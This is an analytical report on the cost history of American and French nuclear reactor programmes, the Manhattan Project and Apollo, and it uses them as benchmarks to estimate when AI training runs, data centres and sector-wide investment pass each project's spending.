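In the mid-1960s, the manufacturers Westinghouse and General Electric agreed to sell a number of plants at fixed prices. The plants cost them far more than they had expected, but the deals turned nuclear power into a commercial industry, according to Gielecki and Hewlett (1994) in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. Orders followed quickly, as counts from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook by the US government's energy statisticians, show:

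| Period | Reactors ordered | Full-power licences issued | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–69 | 81 | 9 | 0 |
| 1970–74 | 143 | 41 | 16 |
| 1975–79 | 13 | 17 | 43 |
| 1980–84 | 0 | 19 | 54 |
| 1985–89 | 0 | 28 | 7 |
| 1990–99 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

American buyers ordered 259 reactors in all and cancelled 124. Orders peaked at 42 in 1973, fell to four in 1975 and stopped after 1978. None of the reactors ordered after 1973 opened. In 1972, the federal Atomic Energy Commission had forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had 98 gigawatts in 2000, about an eighth of the low end of the forecast.

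Spending slowed years after orders did, because utilities were still building the plants they had ordered. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a study for Congress, reports that the yearly financing of new power plants of all kinds rose from about $10 billion in 1970 to more than $28 billion in 1982. That was about 0.9% of GDP in 1970 and 0.8% in 1982, or roughly twice Apollo's peak-year share. These totals include coal plants, so spending on nuclear plants alone was lower.

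### What a kilowatt cost

The usual measure of a reactor's price is its overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if the builder could finish it at once and pay no interest. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, compared utilities' first estimates with the outcome for 75 reactors, in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

| Construction began | Reactors | First estimate | Actual cost | Overrun |
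|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |

The real cost almost quadrupled in eight years. Estimates rose too, but they stayed far below actual costs. Utilities that began building in 1974–75 expected to pay slightly less per kilowatt than the reactors of 1966–67 had actually cost. The small fall in the last row probably means little, because the data cover only reactors completed by 1986 and so omit the slowest projects, which were often the most expensive.

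Later plants needed much more work and material. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a typical plant begun in 1967 took 3.5 hours of craft labour per kilowatt, while plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985 averaged 21.6 hours. The length of cable per megawatt more than doubled. Under new earthquake rules, builders had to use shock absorbers costing thousands of dollars instead of simple pipe supports costing a few hundred. Quality-control paperwork alone could double or triple the price of a steel support.

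Experience lowered a utility's costs by 8% to 10% for each site where it had built before, and by about 15% for each doubling of the capacity at one site. Duke Power, which had built several reactors, expected its McGuire plant to cost $840 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, while the Long Island Lighting Company expected Shoreham to cost about $3,500. More than 60 American utilities had nuclear plants or projects, so many had little chance to learn from their own mistakes.

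### Borrowing against expected demand

American utilities were regional monopolies. State commissions set their prices to cover operating costs plus a return on the money invested in plants. A utility paid for a reactor by selling bonds and shares, and its investors could be almost certain that the commission would let it recover the cost from customers. Gielecki and Hewlett call this arrangement the regulatory bargain. It made slow, expensive projects look safe as long as electricity use kept growing.

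Electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year between 1960 and 1972, fast enough to double in ten years. Most utilities expected that growth to continue. From 1973 to 1982, growth averaged 2.6% a year, a rate at which demand takes 27 years to double. A utility planning twelve years ahead at the old rate would have prepared for demand to reach 2.3 times its starting level, but at the new rate demand would reach only about 1.4 times that level.

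The 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed explain part of the slowdown. Between 1970 and 1982, electricity prices also rose about 4% a year after inflation, reversing twenty years of decline. Higher prices encourage customers to use less electricity, so an expensive new plant could reduce the sales needed to pay for it.

Commissions often allowed a utility to charge customers for a plant only once it was running. Until then, the utility recorded the plant's financing costs as income to collect later but had to pay its lenders in cash. By 1981, this paper income made up almost half of the industry's reported return to shareholders.

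In 1970, almost 80% of utilities had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by 1981 fewer than a quarter did. Investors were then paying an average of 70% of book value, the accounting value of the assets behind the shares, for utility stock. At that price, a utility had to give new shareholders a claim on $100 of assets to raise $70, so each plant it financed by issuing new shares left existing shareholders worse off.

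### Twelve years instead of six

Construction also took longer. Reactors that received construction permits in 1966 took about five years to build, and those with permits from 1971 to 1974 took about ten years on average. Coal plants still took about five years.

Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost *C* of $2 billion, and the utility spends the money in equal amounts at the end of each of *n* years. If interest accumulates at a yearly rate *r*, the bill at completion is

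bill = (*C* ÷ *n*) × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1) ÷ *r*

With interest at 5% above inflation, the bill is $2.27 billion if construction takes six years and $2.65 billion if it takes twelve. Interest accounts for the whole difference, growing from $0.27 billion to $0.65 billion while the amount of concrete and labour stays the same. Investors in reactors usually want a return of more than 5%. At 10% above inflation, the return the Congressional Budget Office assumed for new power plants, the bills are $2.57 billion and $3.56 billion.

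The increase was much larger before adjusting for inflation. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that 7% inflation and 12% interest alone would bring the cost of a twelve-year project to three times its overnight estimate. Adjusted for inflation, the increase was 33%, almost the same as in the example. Construction time matters much less for AI. At 10% interest, the formula adds only 5% to the price of a data centre that takes two years to build.

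### Why utilities stopped ordering

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors after spending about $10 billion on them. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collected their reasons, and many utilities gave more than one. Lower demand forecasts contributed to 52 cancellations, difficulty raising money to 44, changing or uncertain regulation to nearly 40, and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage to 18.

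These problems reinforced one another. A utility with lower demand might have postponed a reactor or used it to replace an oil-fired plant. But postponement added to the cost, and a utility with a weak credit rating had good reason to stop spending. New safety rules made construction slower and more expensive, which increased the interest bill just as rates were rising. A coal plant of the same size began to look like a safer investment because it required less capital and took less time to build.

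The US nuclear industry was already in decline when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities had already placed their last order, and 53 of the 124 cancellations came before 1979. Typical construction costs had more than doubled in real terms between plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978. GAO begins its account of the decline with the oil embargo, inflation and falling demand forecasts. The accident, which popular accounts often blame, did make matters worse. Regulators issued no new operating licences for ten months, and the Breakthrough Institute argues in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs went "through the roof" for plants then under construction.

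Private investors financed these plants, but customers and taxpayers bore most of the losses. The Energy Information Administration modelled a cancelled plant under the most common regulatory treatment, in which customers repay the utility's spending over ten years without interest. In that model, shareholders and lenders bore about 28% of the loss, customers 30% and taxpayers 43%. Taxpayers bore a share because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income. AI lenders cannot count on captive customers to share a loss.

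### The Washington default

Public utilities got into trouble too. The Washington Public Power Supply System was a public body that local utilities in Washington state set up to build power plants. It had no shareholders and raised money by selling tax-exempt bonds to private investors. In the 1970s, it set out to build five reactors at about the same time.

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, backed the bonds for the first three reactors. Eighty-eight local utilities promised to repay the debt for the fourth and fifth, even if those plants never produced electricity. By 1981, the estimated cost of all five had risen from about $4 billion to $24 billion. The Supply System cancelled the fourth and fifth in January 1982.

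In April 1983, the Energy Information Administration warned that a public utility without shareholders could only make customers pay for a cancelled plant or default on its bonds, which might ruin its ability to borrow. Two months later, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's local utilities had lacked the legal power to make their promise. That summer, the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest default by an American public borrower until then.

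Investors in the bonds for the first three reactors continued to receive their money, even though the Supply System completed only one of those plants. The same public body issued all the bonds, so public ownership did not determine who got paid. Payment depended on Bonneville's backing and on whether a court would enforce the promise behind the debt.

### France's state-directed fleet

The French government launched its main nuclear programme in 1974, a few months after the oil embargo. The state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF) ordered reactors in series from a single manufacturer. EDF nearly completed the engineering for each plant before starting work on it, and the first plant of each type served as a full-scale model for the rest. A French plant took about half as many hours of work per kilowatt as an American one, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

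By the end of the programme, EDF had built 58 reactors of the same basic type, with a combined capacity of about 63 gigawatts. After closing two and opening one, France had 57 reactors in 2024, as Dalton (2025) reports in *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World*. The United States had 94.

The national audit court, the Cour des comptes, published the fleet's construction costs in 2012. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, show how much the total depends on what it covers:

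| What the total covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Basic construction | €73 billion |
| Plus engineering, related labour and pre-operating costs | €83 billion |
| Plus interest during construction, as counted by the court | €96 billion |
| Plus interest during construction, as reported by EDF | €106 billion |

The €83 billion total is about €1,300 per kilowatt. At 2010 prices and exchange rates, this was a little over half the average for the 75 American reactors. The total averaged about €3 billion a year over nearly 30 years, or roughly 0.3% of French GDP in the 1980s. The peak-year share must have been higher, since EDF began most of the reactors within about ten years.

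### Did builders learn?

Grubler (2010) estimates in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that French reactors finished after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per unit of capacity as those of 1974, after inflation. Costs rose despite central decision-making, stable regulation and standard designs, which should make plants cheaper as builders gain experience.

Grubler had to reconstruct these costs from public records. After the audit court released its own figures, *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, found that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Costs fell as builders gained experience with reactors of the same size and type, but the move to larger models made the fleet more expensive.

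Costs can fall within each series of reactors while rising across the programme. Suppose the first reactor in a series costs 100 per unit of capacity and the last costs 90. If EDF then introduces a larger model whose first reactor costs 130 and whose last costs 117, costs have fallen by 10% within each series but risen from 100 to 117 over the programme.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some places and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

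Koomey and colleagues raised several objections. Lovering and colleagues used overnight costs, which omit the interest that accumulates during delays. They based their French costs on the audit court's narrow figure of €73 billion. Part of the early American decline came from small demonstration reactors that had little in common with later plants. In the modern era, costs appeared to fall only in South Korea, and the country's nuclear utility supplied those figures without an independent audit.

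Overnight costs are a reasonable measure of whether builders became more efficient, but not of whether investors could afford the plants. The wide differences between countries support Lovering and colleagues' claim that large cost increases are not inevitable. Their data give much less reason to expect costs to fall as a country builds more reactors, because costs rose after 1970 in almost every country they studied.

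Koomey and colleagues think reactors differ from solar panels because workers build reactors on site, whereas factories mass-produce panels. An AI data centre involves both kinds of production. Factory-made servers and network equipment account for nearly two thirds of the purchase cost in Epoch AI's model, and experience with reactors is more relevant to the rest.

### Vogtle and Hinkley Point C

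The United States and Europe have since tried to restart construction with newer designs. Georgia Power and its partners planned to add two reactors to the Vogtle plant in Georgia for about $14 billion and open them in 2016 and 2017. Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017 while building them. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024, according to Dalton. By then, the total cost including financing had reached about $35 billion, 2.5 times the first estimate.

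Government support made it easier to continue. The federal government guaranteed about $12 billion of loans, and Georgia law let the utility charge customers for financing costs during construction. This reduced the build-up of unpaid interest that had hurt utilities in the 1970s. Critics had argued since at least the 1980s that such charges weaken a utility's incentive to control costs. In South Carolina, customers had also paid in advance for two reactors of the same design, but the owners abandoned the reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

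EDF approved Hinkley Point C, a pair of reactors in south-west England, in 2016. It expected to spend £18 billion in 2015 prices and start the first reactor in 2025. In January 2024, it raised the estimate to between £31 billion and £35 billion in the same prices and pushed the expected start back to between 2029 and 2031. The British government had promised a fixed price for the electricity for 35 years, but EDF and its Chinese partner took the risk of construction overruns.

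EDF's cost estimate for Flamanville 3 in France, which opened in 2024, also rose, from €3.3 billion to more than €13 billion. Both projects came after a long gap in orders and used a new design, so they lacked the experienced workforce and repeated designs of the 1980s, and state ownership did not make up for this.

### What bent each programme

American reactor orders declined because growth in electricity demand slowed while reactors were taking longer to build and becoming harder to finance. The French programme slowed later, after it had achieved most of what the government wanted. By the late 1980s, reactors supplied about three quarters of France's electricity, and EDF had more capacity than it needed. American utilities stopped ordering reactors while they still had many fossil-fuel plants to replace, and nuclear power never supplied much more than a fifth of the country's electricity.

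Ownership explains part of this difference. State support made it easier for EDF to keep borrowing when interest rates were high, and a single national utility could repeat designs in a way that dozens of American companies could not. But the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US government, could also raise money easily, yet it cancelled four reactors in 1982. The Energy Information Administration thought the TVA could not justify finishing at least four more, because lower demand forecasts meant they would not be needed soon enough. Six reactors belonging to public utilities accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion lost on cancellations by the end of 1982.

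Even with private finance, American buyers ordered 143 reactors in the five years to 1974, about two and a half times as many as EDF built in its entire programme. Relying on private investors probably made it easier to start so many projects at once, but harder to continue them when the forecasts proved wrong.

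## The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The US government was the only buyer of the first atomic bombs and Moon landings, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and neither had to earn money. Commercial reactors did depend on demand, and American utilities stopped ordering them partly because their customers no longer needed the extra electricity. Writers on AI often use the Manhattan Project and Apollo to gauge what a rich country will spend on one technical goal, usually as a share of GDP. Their figures range from 0.4% to 2.2%, largely because of errors and differences in what they count.

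### What each project cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, in the dollars of the time, between 1942 and 1946. The original estimate was about $148 million, so the cost grew fifteenfold, more than the Webb telescope's did. Most members of Congress could not object because they did not know what the money was for. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project.

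About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money paid for making bomb fuel, mainly at factories in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Only 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The government paid for several production methods at once because it did not know which would work. Two of the uranium enrichment plants cost about $500 million each.

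In its peak year, the Manhattan Project accounted for 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal spending. A note to the Congressional Research Service's table gives that year as 1946, which is probably a mistake. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the costliest year and puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, which leaves only about $0.3 billion for 1946. The two percentages also fit 1944 better, because together they imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, a wartime level. GDP in fiscal 1944 was $209 billion, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*, so the project spent roughly $0.8 billion that year.

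The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion, unadjusted for inflation. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019), of the space advocacy group the Planetary Society, warns against using the NASA table behind that total because it omits salaries, overheads and the construction of facilities such as today's Kennedy and Johnson space centres. Using the original budget documents, Dreier calculates a cost of $25.8 billion, within 2% of the total that NASA reported to Congress in 1973.

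The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's cost at $309 billion in 2025 dollars, adjusted with a NASA price index for aerospace projects. That index has risen much faster than prices in general. With a general price index, the cost would be about $200 billion.

Dreier's yearly figures, reprinted in Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?*, allow a fresh calculation of Apollo's share of GDP:

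| Fiscal year | Apollo spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.30 billion | 0.06% |
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | 0.50% |
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | 0.44% |
| 1967 | $3.38 billion | 0.42% |
| 1969 | $2.45 billion | 0.26% |
| 1971 | $1.11 billion | 0.10% |
| 1973 | $0.18 billion | 0.01% |

The annual figures for Apollo are mostly contracts signed in each year, and the payments may have come later. Adjusted for inflation, spending peaked in 1966, at 0.44% of GDP. Its share of GDP was larger in 1964, when spending was nearly as high and the economy was smaller.

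### Why the published shares disagree

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at around 1% of GDP. The figure comes from a 2017 study by Allen and Chan, who divided the project's three-year cost of $2 billion by GDP for 1945 alone. That is a reasonable way to express the total cost, but it is more than twice the share of GDP spent in any single year. Carey used 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, as the most the US government might spend on one AI experiment. Using the peak-year share of 0.4% would have lowered that limit to $80 billion.

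Carey also disagrees with Berg and Ho about NASA's peak share of GDP, giving about 0.5% where they give about 0.8%. Carey's figure relies on the table that Dreier criticises, where the "NASA total" of $4.5 billion covers only research and development. NASA's full budget in fiscal 1966 was about $5.9 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, so Berg and Ho's figure is correct.

Apollo's share of federal spending was 2.2%, but Lohn and Musser used that figure as its share of GDP. At 2.2% of GDP, Apollo would have cost $16.6 billion in 1966 alone, nearly three times NASA's whole budget. Their benchmark of $450 billion implies a GDP of about $20.5 trillion, so the correct benchmark was 0.4% of that, or $82 billion ($90 billion including indirect costs). Because they assumed that AI training costs would double every 3.4 months, the correction makes those costs pass Apollo's only about eight months earlier.

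### Why the spending fell

Spending on both projects peaked before they reached their goals, as is normal for large development projects. Building the plants accounted for 73% of the Manhattan Project's spending to the end of 1945, and running them cost much less. Monthly spending peaked around 1944 and fell quickly after the autumn of 1945, as a graph in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows.

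Apollo followed a similar pattern. Its funding grew tenfold in the first few years (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Spending on new facilities then fell from $638 million in fiscal 1964 to $29 million two years later, and spending on rockets fell by more than 60% between 1966 and 1969. In fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first landing, Apollo's spending was about a third below its peak, adjusted for inflation.

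The government had not run out of money in either case. In 1996 dollars, the Manhattan Project had cost $20 billion by August 1945, while the United States spent $64 billion on tanks and about $3.3 trillion on the whole war. Spending on nuclear weapons later rose far above the project's level. According to figures Carey quotes, nuclear weapons took an average of 30% of the defence budget from 1947 to 1952, and defence took 15% of GDP in 1952. These figures suggest that nuclear weapons took about 4.5% of GDP in 1952, roughly ten times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share. Carey applies the 4.5% to several years, but it is too high for those before the Korean War, when defence took a much smaller share of GDP. Even so, the United States was willing to spend more than 0.4% of GDP on nuclear weapons.

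The evidence from Apollo is more mixed. NASA's 1973 budget proposal said that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no further funding for it. But Congress could have moved the money to another large space project as Apollo wound down, and instead NASA's whole budget fell steeply from its mid-1960s peak. The Planetary Society calls the earlier spending "unsustainable". The economy was still growing, so the limit was probably political. Congress would not keep paying that much for space once the United States was close to winning the race to the Moon.

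Apollo shows that the United States could spend between 0.4% and 0.5% of GDP on one peacetime goal for four years in a row, but neither Apollo nor the Manhattan Project shows the most the country could have afforded. The two projects are also a poor guide to when AI spending will slow, because both had a goal they could complete, whereas AI developers usually start on the next model as soon as they release one.

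### A national AI project at Apollo's scale

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the US government could carry out if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent as heavily as in those years. At the time, 0.4% of GDP was about $122 billion a year and 0.8% was about $244 billion. They assumed the larger sum for three years:

combined chip speed = $244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

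The 0.8 leaves a fifth of the budget for costs other than hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with price-performance improving by 30% a year. The last factor is the H100's computing speed per dollar. The result is equivalent to about 17 million H100s, which would perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days at 40% utilisation. Berg and Ho double this to 1.2 × 10²⁹ by assuming 8-bit arithmetic.

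Berg and Ho's better-known figure of 27 million H100-equivalents comes from a second method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American companies. They write that these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, although the assumptions of the first method would give 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their main estimate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the results of the two methods and is 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation and about 400 times Grok 4's.

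The project would cost about $730 billion over three years. The amortised hardware cost of the final training run would be around $40 billion.

Most of that money might not add to total spending. In the second calculation, American companies would already spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, nearly as much as the government would spend in the first. A national project would then mainly put the chips under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and allow larger training runs about a year earlier. The four largest cloud companies now plan to spend about three times NASA's peak share of GDP in 2026, so pooling matters even more than when Berg and Ho made their estimate.

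Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. They assume that new hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. Their estimate now looks too low. Colossus 2 has about 630 watts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, and at that rate 27 million would need 17 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Chips bought in 2027 should be more efficient, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

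Berg and Ho point to 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 as a source of power. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could put its own orders ahead of other customers', much as the Manhattan Project did. Those plants would not be enough if the project needed 17 gigawatts at one site, but it could spread the training run over several sites.

The estimate depends on plentiful funding and strong political support, and Berg and Ho do not predict that the project will happen. A war over Taiwan might persuade the government to start it, but could also cut off the supply of chips. Buying so many chips could also raise their price. Developers need time for experiments and trial runs before a very large run, however much money they have. As of December 2026, the government had not pooled the companies' chips, so a run of this size by the end of 2027 looks very unlikely.

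### The claim that AI has outspent both

TechRadar reported in 2026 that AI had cost more than Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the International Space Station combined. It put investment in AI since 2013 at nearly $1.6 trillion, compared with about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo after adjusting for inflation. On these figures, AI has cost about five times as much as those two projects together.

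AI's lead is much smaller when costs are measured as a share of GDP. The yearly shares add up to about 3.4% of one year's GDP for Apollo and 1% for the Manhattan Project. Together, they would equal about $1.3 trillion in the 2025 US economy, so AI's $1.6 trillion is only about a fifth more. The AI figure is also a worldwide total, whereas the United States alone paid for nearly all of both projects.

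TechRadar's two AI figures must cover different things, because the article's $2.5 trillion forecast for 2026 alone is more than its total for all the years since 2013. Investment totals can also include takeovers of existing companies, which don't fund new chips or buildings.

The claim is stronger if we compare yearly spending. The four cloud companies plan to spend about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, roughly five times Apollo's share in its peak year. Even if only half of that money paid for AI in the United States, the share would be more than twice Apollo's.

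A single site takes a much smaller share of GDP. Colossus 2's estimated cost of $36 billion is about as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's prices. It is about 0.12% of today's GDP, less than a third of the share that the Manhattan Project took in 1944 alone. Apollo cost more than five times as much as Colossus 2, even with the lower adjustment for inflation.

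## When AI spending passes each project, and how earlier forecasts fared

Colossus 2 already costs about as much as several of the earlier projects. The table gives each project's cost in 2026 dollars. These are rough conversions, most of them based on consumer prices.

| Project | Cost in today's dollars | Peak-year share of GDP | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting Super Collider | $25 billion planned, $5 billion spent | about 0.01% in its last year | 1993, cancellation |
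| Large Hadron Collider | $10–15 billion | many countries paid | 1990s, flat budgets |
| James Webb Space Telescope | about $13 billion | not known | no clear bend, but delayed successors |
| ITER | $23–70 billion | many countries pay | no clear bend, but Europe is spreading its money |
| American reactors | nearly $500 billion | below 0.9% | 1974–78, weak demand and costly finance |
| French reactors | about $130 billion | above 0.3% | late 1980s, enough capacity |
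| Manhattan Project | about $36 billion | 0.4% | 1945–46, goal reached |
| Apollo | $200–300 billion | 0.5% | 1966, goal in sight and political support fading |

The figure for American reactors is the average real cost per gigawatt of 75 completed reactors, multiplied by the 98 gigawatts in service in 2000. It excludes interest and cancelled plants.

These projects stopped at very different scales. The United States gave up on the Super Collider after spending about a hundredth of what the country's nuclear reactors cost. But if AI costs grew 3.5-fold a year, they would rise a hundredfold in less than four years.

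### Crossing dates for a training run

If costs grow at a steady rate, the time until they reach a given sum is

years = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The most expensive known training run is still Grok 4, which cost about $0.5 billion in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. The United States spent roughly $5 billion on the Super Collider, and the finished machine would have cost roughly $25 billion. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI currently estimates, it would take 1.8 years from Grok 4 to reach $5 billion and 3.1 years to reach $25 billion. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found, it would take 2.6 and 4.5 years.

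Starting from Anthropic's disclosure gives much later dates. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit Kaplan gave for most of the Claude models released in 2026, costs about $0.14 billion. The table also includes annual doubling, which is roughly how fast the record has grown since GPT-4 on Poleg's chart.

| Starting point | Yearly growth | $5 billion run | $25 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion, mid-2025 | 3.5-fold | spring 2027 | summer 2028 |
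| $0.5 billion, mid-2025 | 2.4-fold | early 2028 | end of 2029 |
| $0.5 billion, mid-2025 | 2-fold | autumn 2028 | early 2031 |
| $0.14 billion, December 2026 | 3.5-fold | late 2029 | early 2031 |
| $0.14 billion, December 2026 | 2.4-fold | early 2031 | late 2032 |
| $0.14 billion, December 2026 | 2-fold | early 2032 | mid-2034 |

The earliest date looks unlikely because it requires a run ten times as expensive as any known one within about six months. The later starting point is probably below the actual record, since Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded the ceiling. If the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 costs about $1.1 billion, as Nesov's guess implies, either published growth rate would put a $5 billion run in 2028.

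At the growth rates in the table, the purchase cost of the hardware for a training run reaches any given sum two to three and a half years before the run's amortised cost does. By the amortisation formula, a 100-day run uses up about 9% of the value of new hardware. A $5 billion run would therefore need about $57 billion of hardware, and a $25 billion run about $285 billion, which is close to the higher estimate for Apollo.

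Developers might also slow down on purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Such a limit would apply to capability, so a developer could reach it through better algorithms, without a more expensive training run.

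### What clusters, companies and the sector have passed

Even at the bottom of its uncertainty range, $24 billion, Colossus 2 costs more than the LHC, the Webb telescope or CERN's proposed $19 billion collider. At the central estimate of $36 billion, it costs more than the Super Collider would have, and about as much as the Manhattan Project. ITER's cost is too uncertain to say whether Colossus 2 is more expensive. Microsoft's Fairwater campus should cost more than $100 billion when complete, which is above even the highest estimate for ITER.

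The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Because price-performance improves 49% a year, the cost of the record site grows only about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, one site would cost $200 billion, the lower estimate for Apollo, around the end of 2028. At the slower 1.9-fold rate measured since 2019, it would reach that cost in mid-2029. Matching Apollo's total cost as a share of the economy would take about $1 trillion, which a single site would reach in late 2030 at the faster rate or late 2031 at the slower one.

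A developer's yearly compute bill is most naturally compared with one year of spending on a national programme. OpenAI's expected bill for 2026 is $50 billion. After adjusting for consumer prices, Apollo's costliest year comes to about $34 billion and the Manhattan Project's to about $15 billion. As a share of GDP, OpenAI's bill is still well below both projects, at 0.16%.

If OpenAI's bill tripled again, it would be $150 billion in 2027, close to Apollo's peak of 0.5% of GDP. OpenAI's plans suggest slightly slower growth. According to Epoch AI, the company expects its data-centre capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year in 2026 and 2027, instead of tripling. If the bill grew at the same rate, it would be about $125 billion in 2027, close to the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP.

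The sector passed both projects earlier. In the second quarter of 2025, the largest technology companies spent $97 billion on capital equipment, or 1.28% of that quarter's US GDP, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2025). The newsletter estimated that 70% to 75% of this was spent in the United States, which lowers the share to between 0.9% and 1%. That share was still larger than NASA's whole budget at its peak, and about the same as the yearly financing of all American power plants in 1970.

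Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The increase alone is larger than Apollo's peak share. As a share of the economy, the build-out is still much smaller than the railways were. Understanding AI reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated railway investment peaked at about 6% of the US economy in the 1880s.

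The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, more than the estimated cost of the whole American reactor fleet. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, more than the lower estimate for Apollo. Not all of this spending is for AI.

The research firm TrendForce tracks a wider group of nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms. It expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce has raised its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60%. If American AI investment grew by 60% a year and GDP by 5%, AI's share of GDP would rise from 1.4% to the railways' 6% in the second half of 2029.

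### Forecasts from 2018 to 2022

In July 2018, Carey asked how long the largest AI experiments could keep growing before nobody could afford them. OpenAI had estimated that the computation used in these experiments was doubling about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The amount of computation a dollar could buy was growing tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey projected from the cost of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which was perhaps $10 million including preparatory experiments.

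Carey took $20 billion as the most a private company might spend on one experiment, because Amazon and Google each had research budgets of about that size. Costs would have to rise 2,000-fold to get there:

1.1 to 1.4 years × log₁₀(2,000) ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years

Carey rounded this to between 3.5 and 4.5 years. The US government, with an assumed limit of $200 billion, could continue the trend for five to six years. Carey presented these times as upper bounds, and noted that specialised chips 1,000 times as cost-effective would add only three or four years.

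The trend ended within Carey's limits, but not for lack of money. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, around the time the trend should have reached $20 billion, and its final training run cost about $40 million. Carey also underestimated what companies would spend on clusters. Colossus 2 costs almost twice the supposed private limit, and Amazon plans to spend more on capital equipment in 2026 than Carey thought the government could spend on one experiment. Nobody has yet approached the limit for a single run, though, so these figures don't disprove it.

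Lohn and Musser priced the same trend, with a doubling time of 3.4 months, at Google's advertised rental rates. They assumed the chips ran constantly at full speed, which kept their estimates low. On that trend, a run would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021. It would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser-fusion laboratory, by October 2022, as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and as much as US GDP in June 2026.

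Lohn and Musser also checked whether cheaper computing would delay the GDP crossing. If the computation a dollar could buy doubled every four years, the crossing would move from June to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. They therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and thought it might have broken already.

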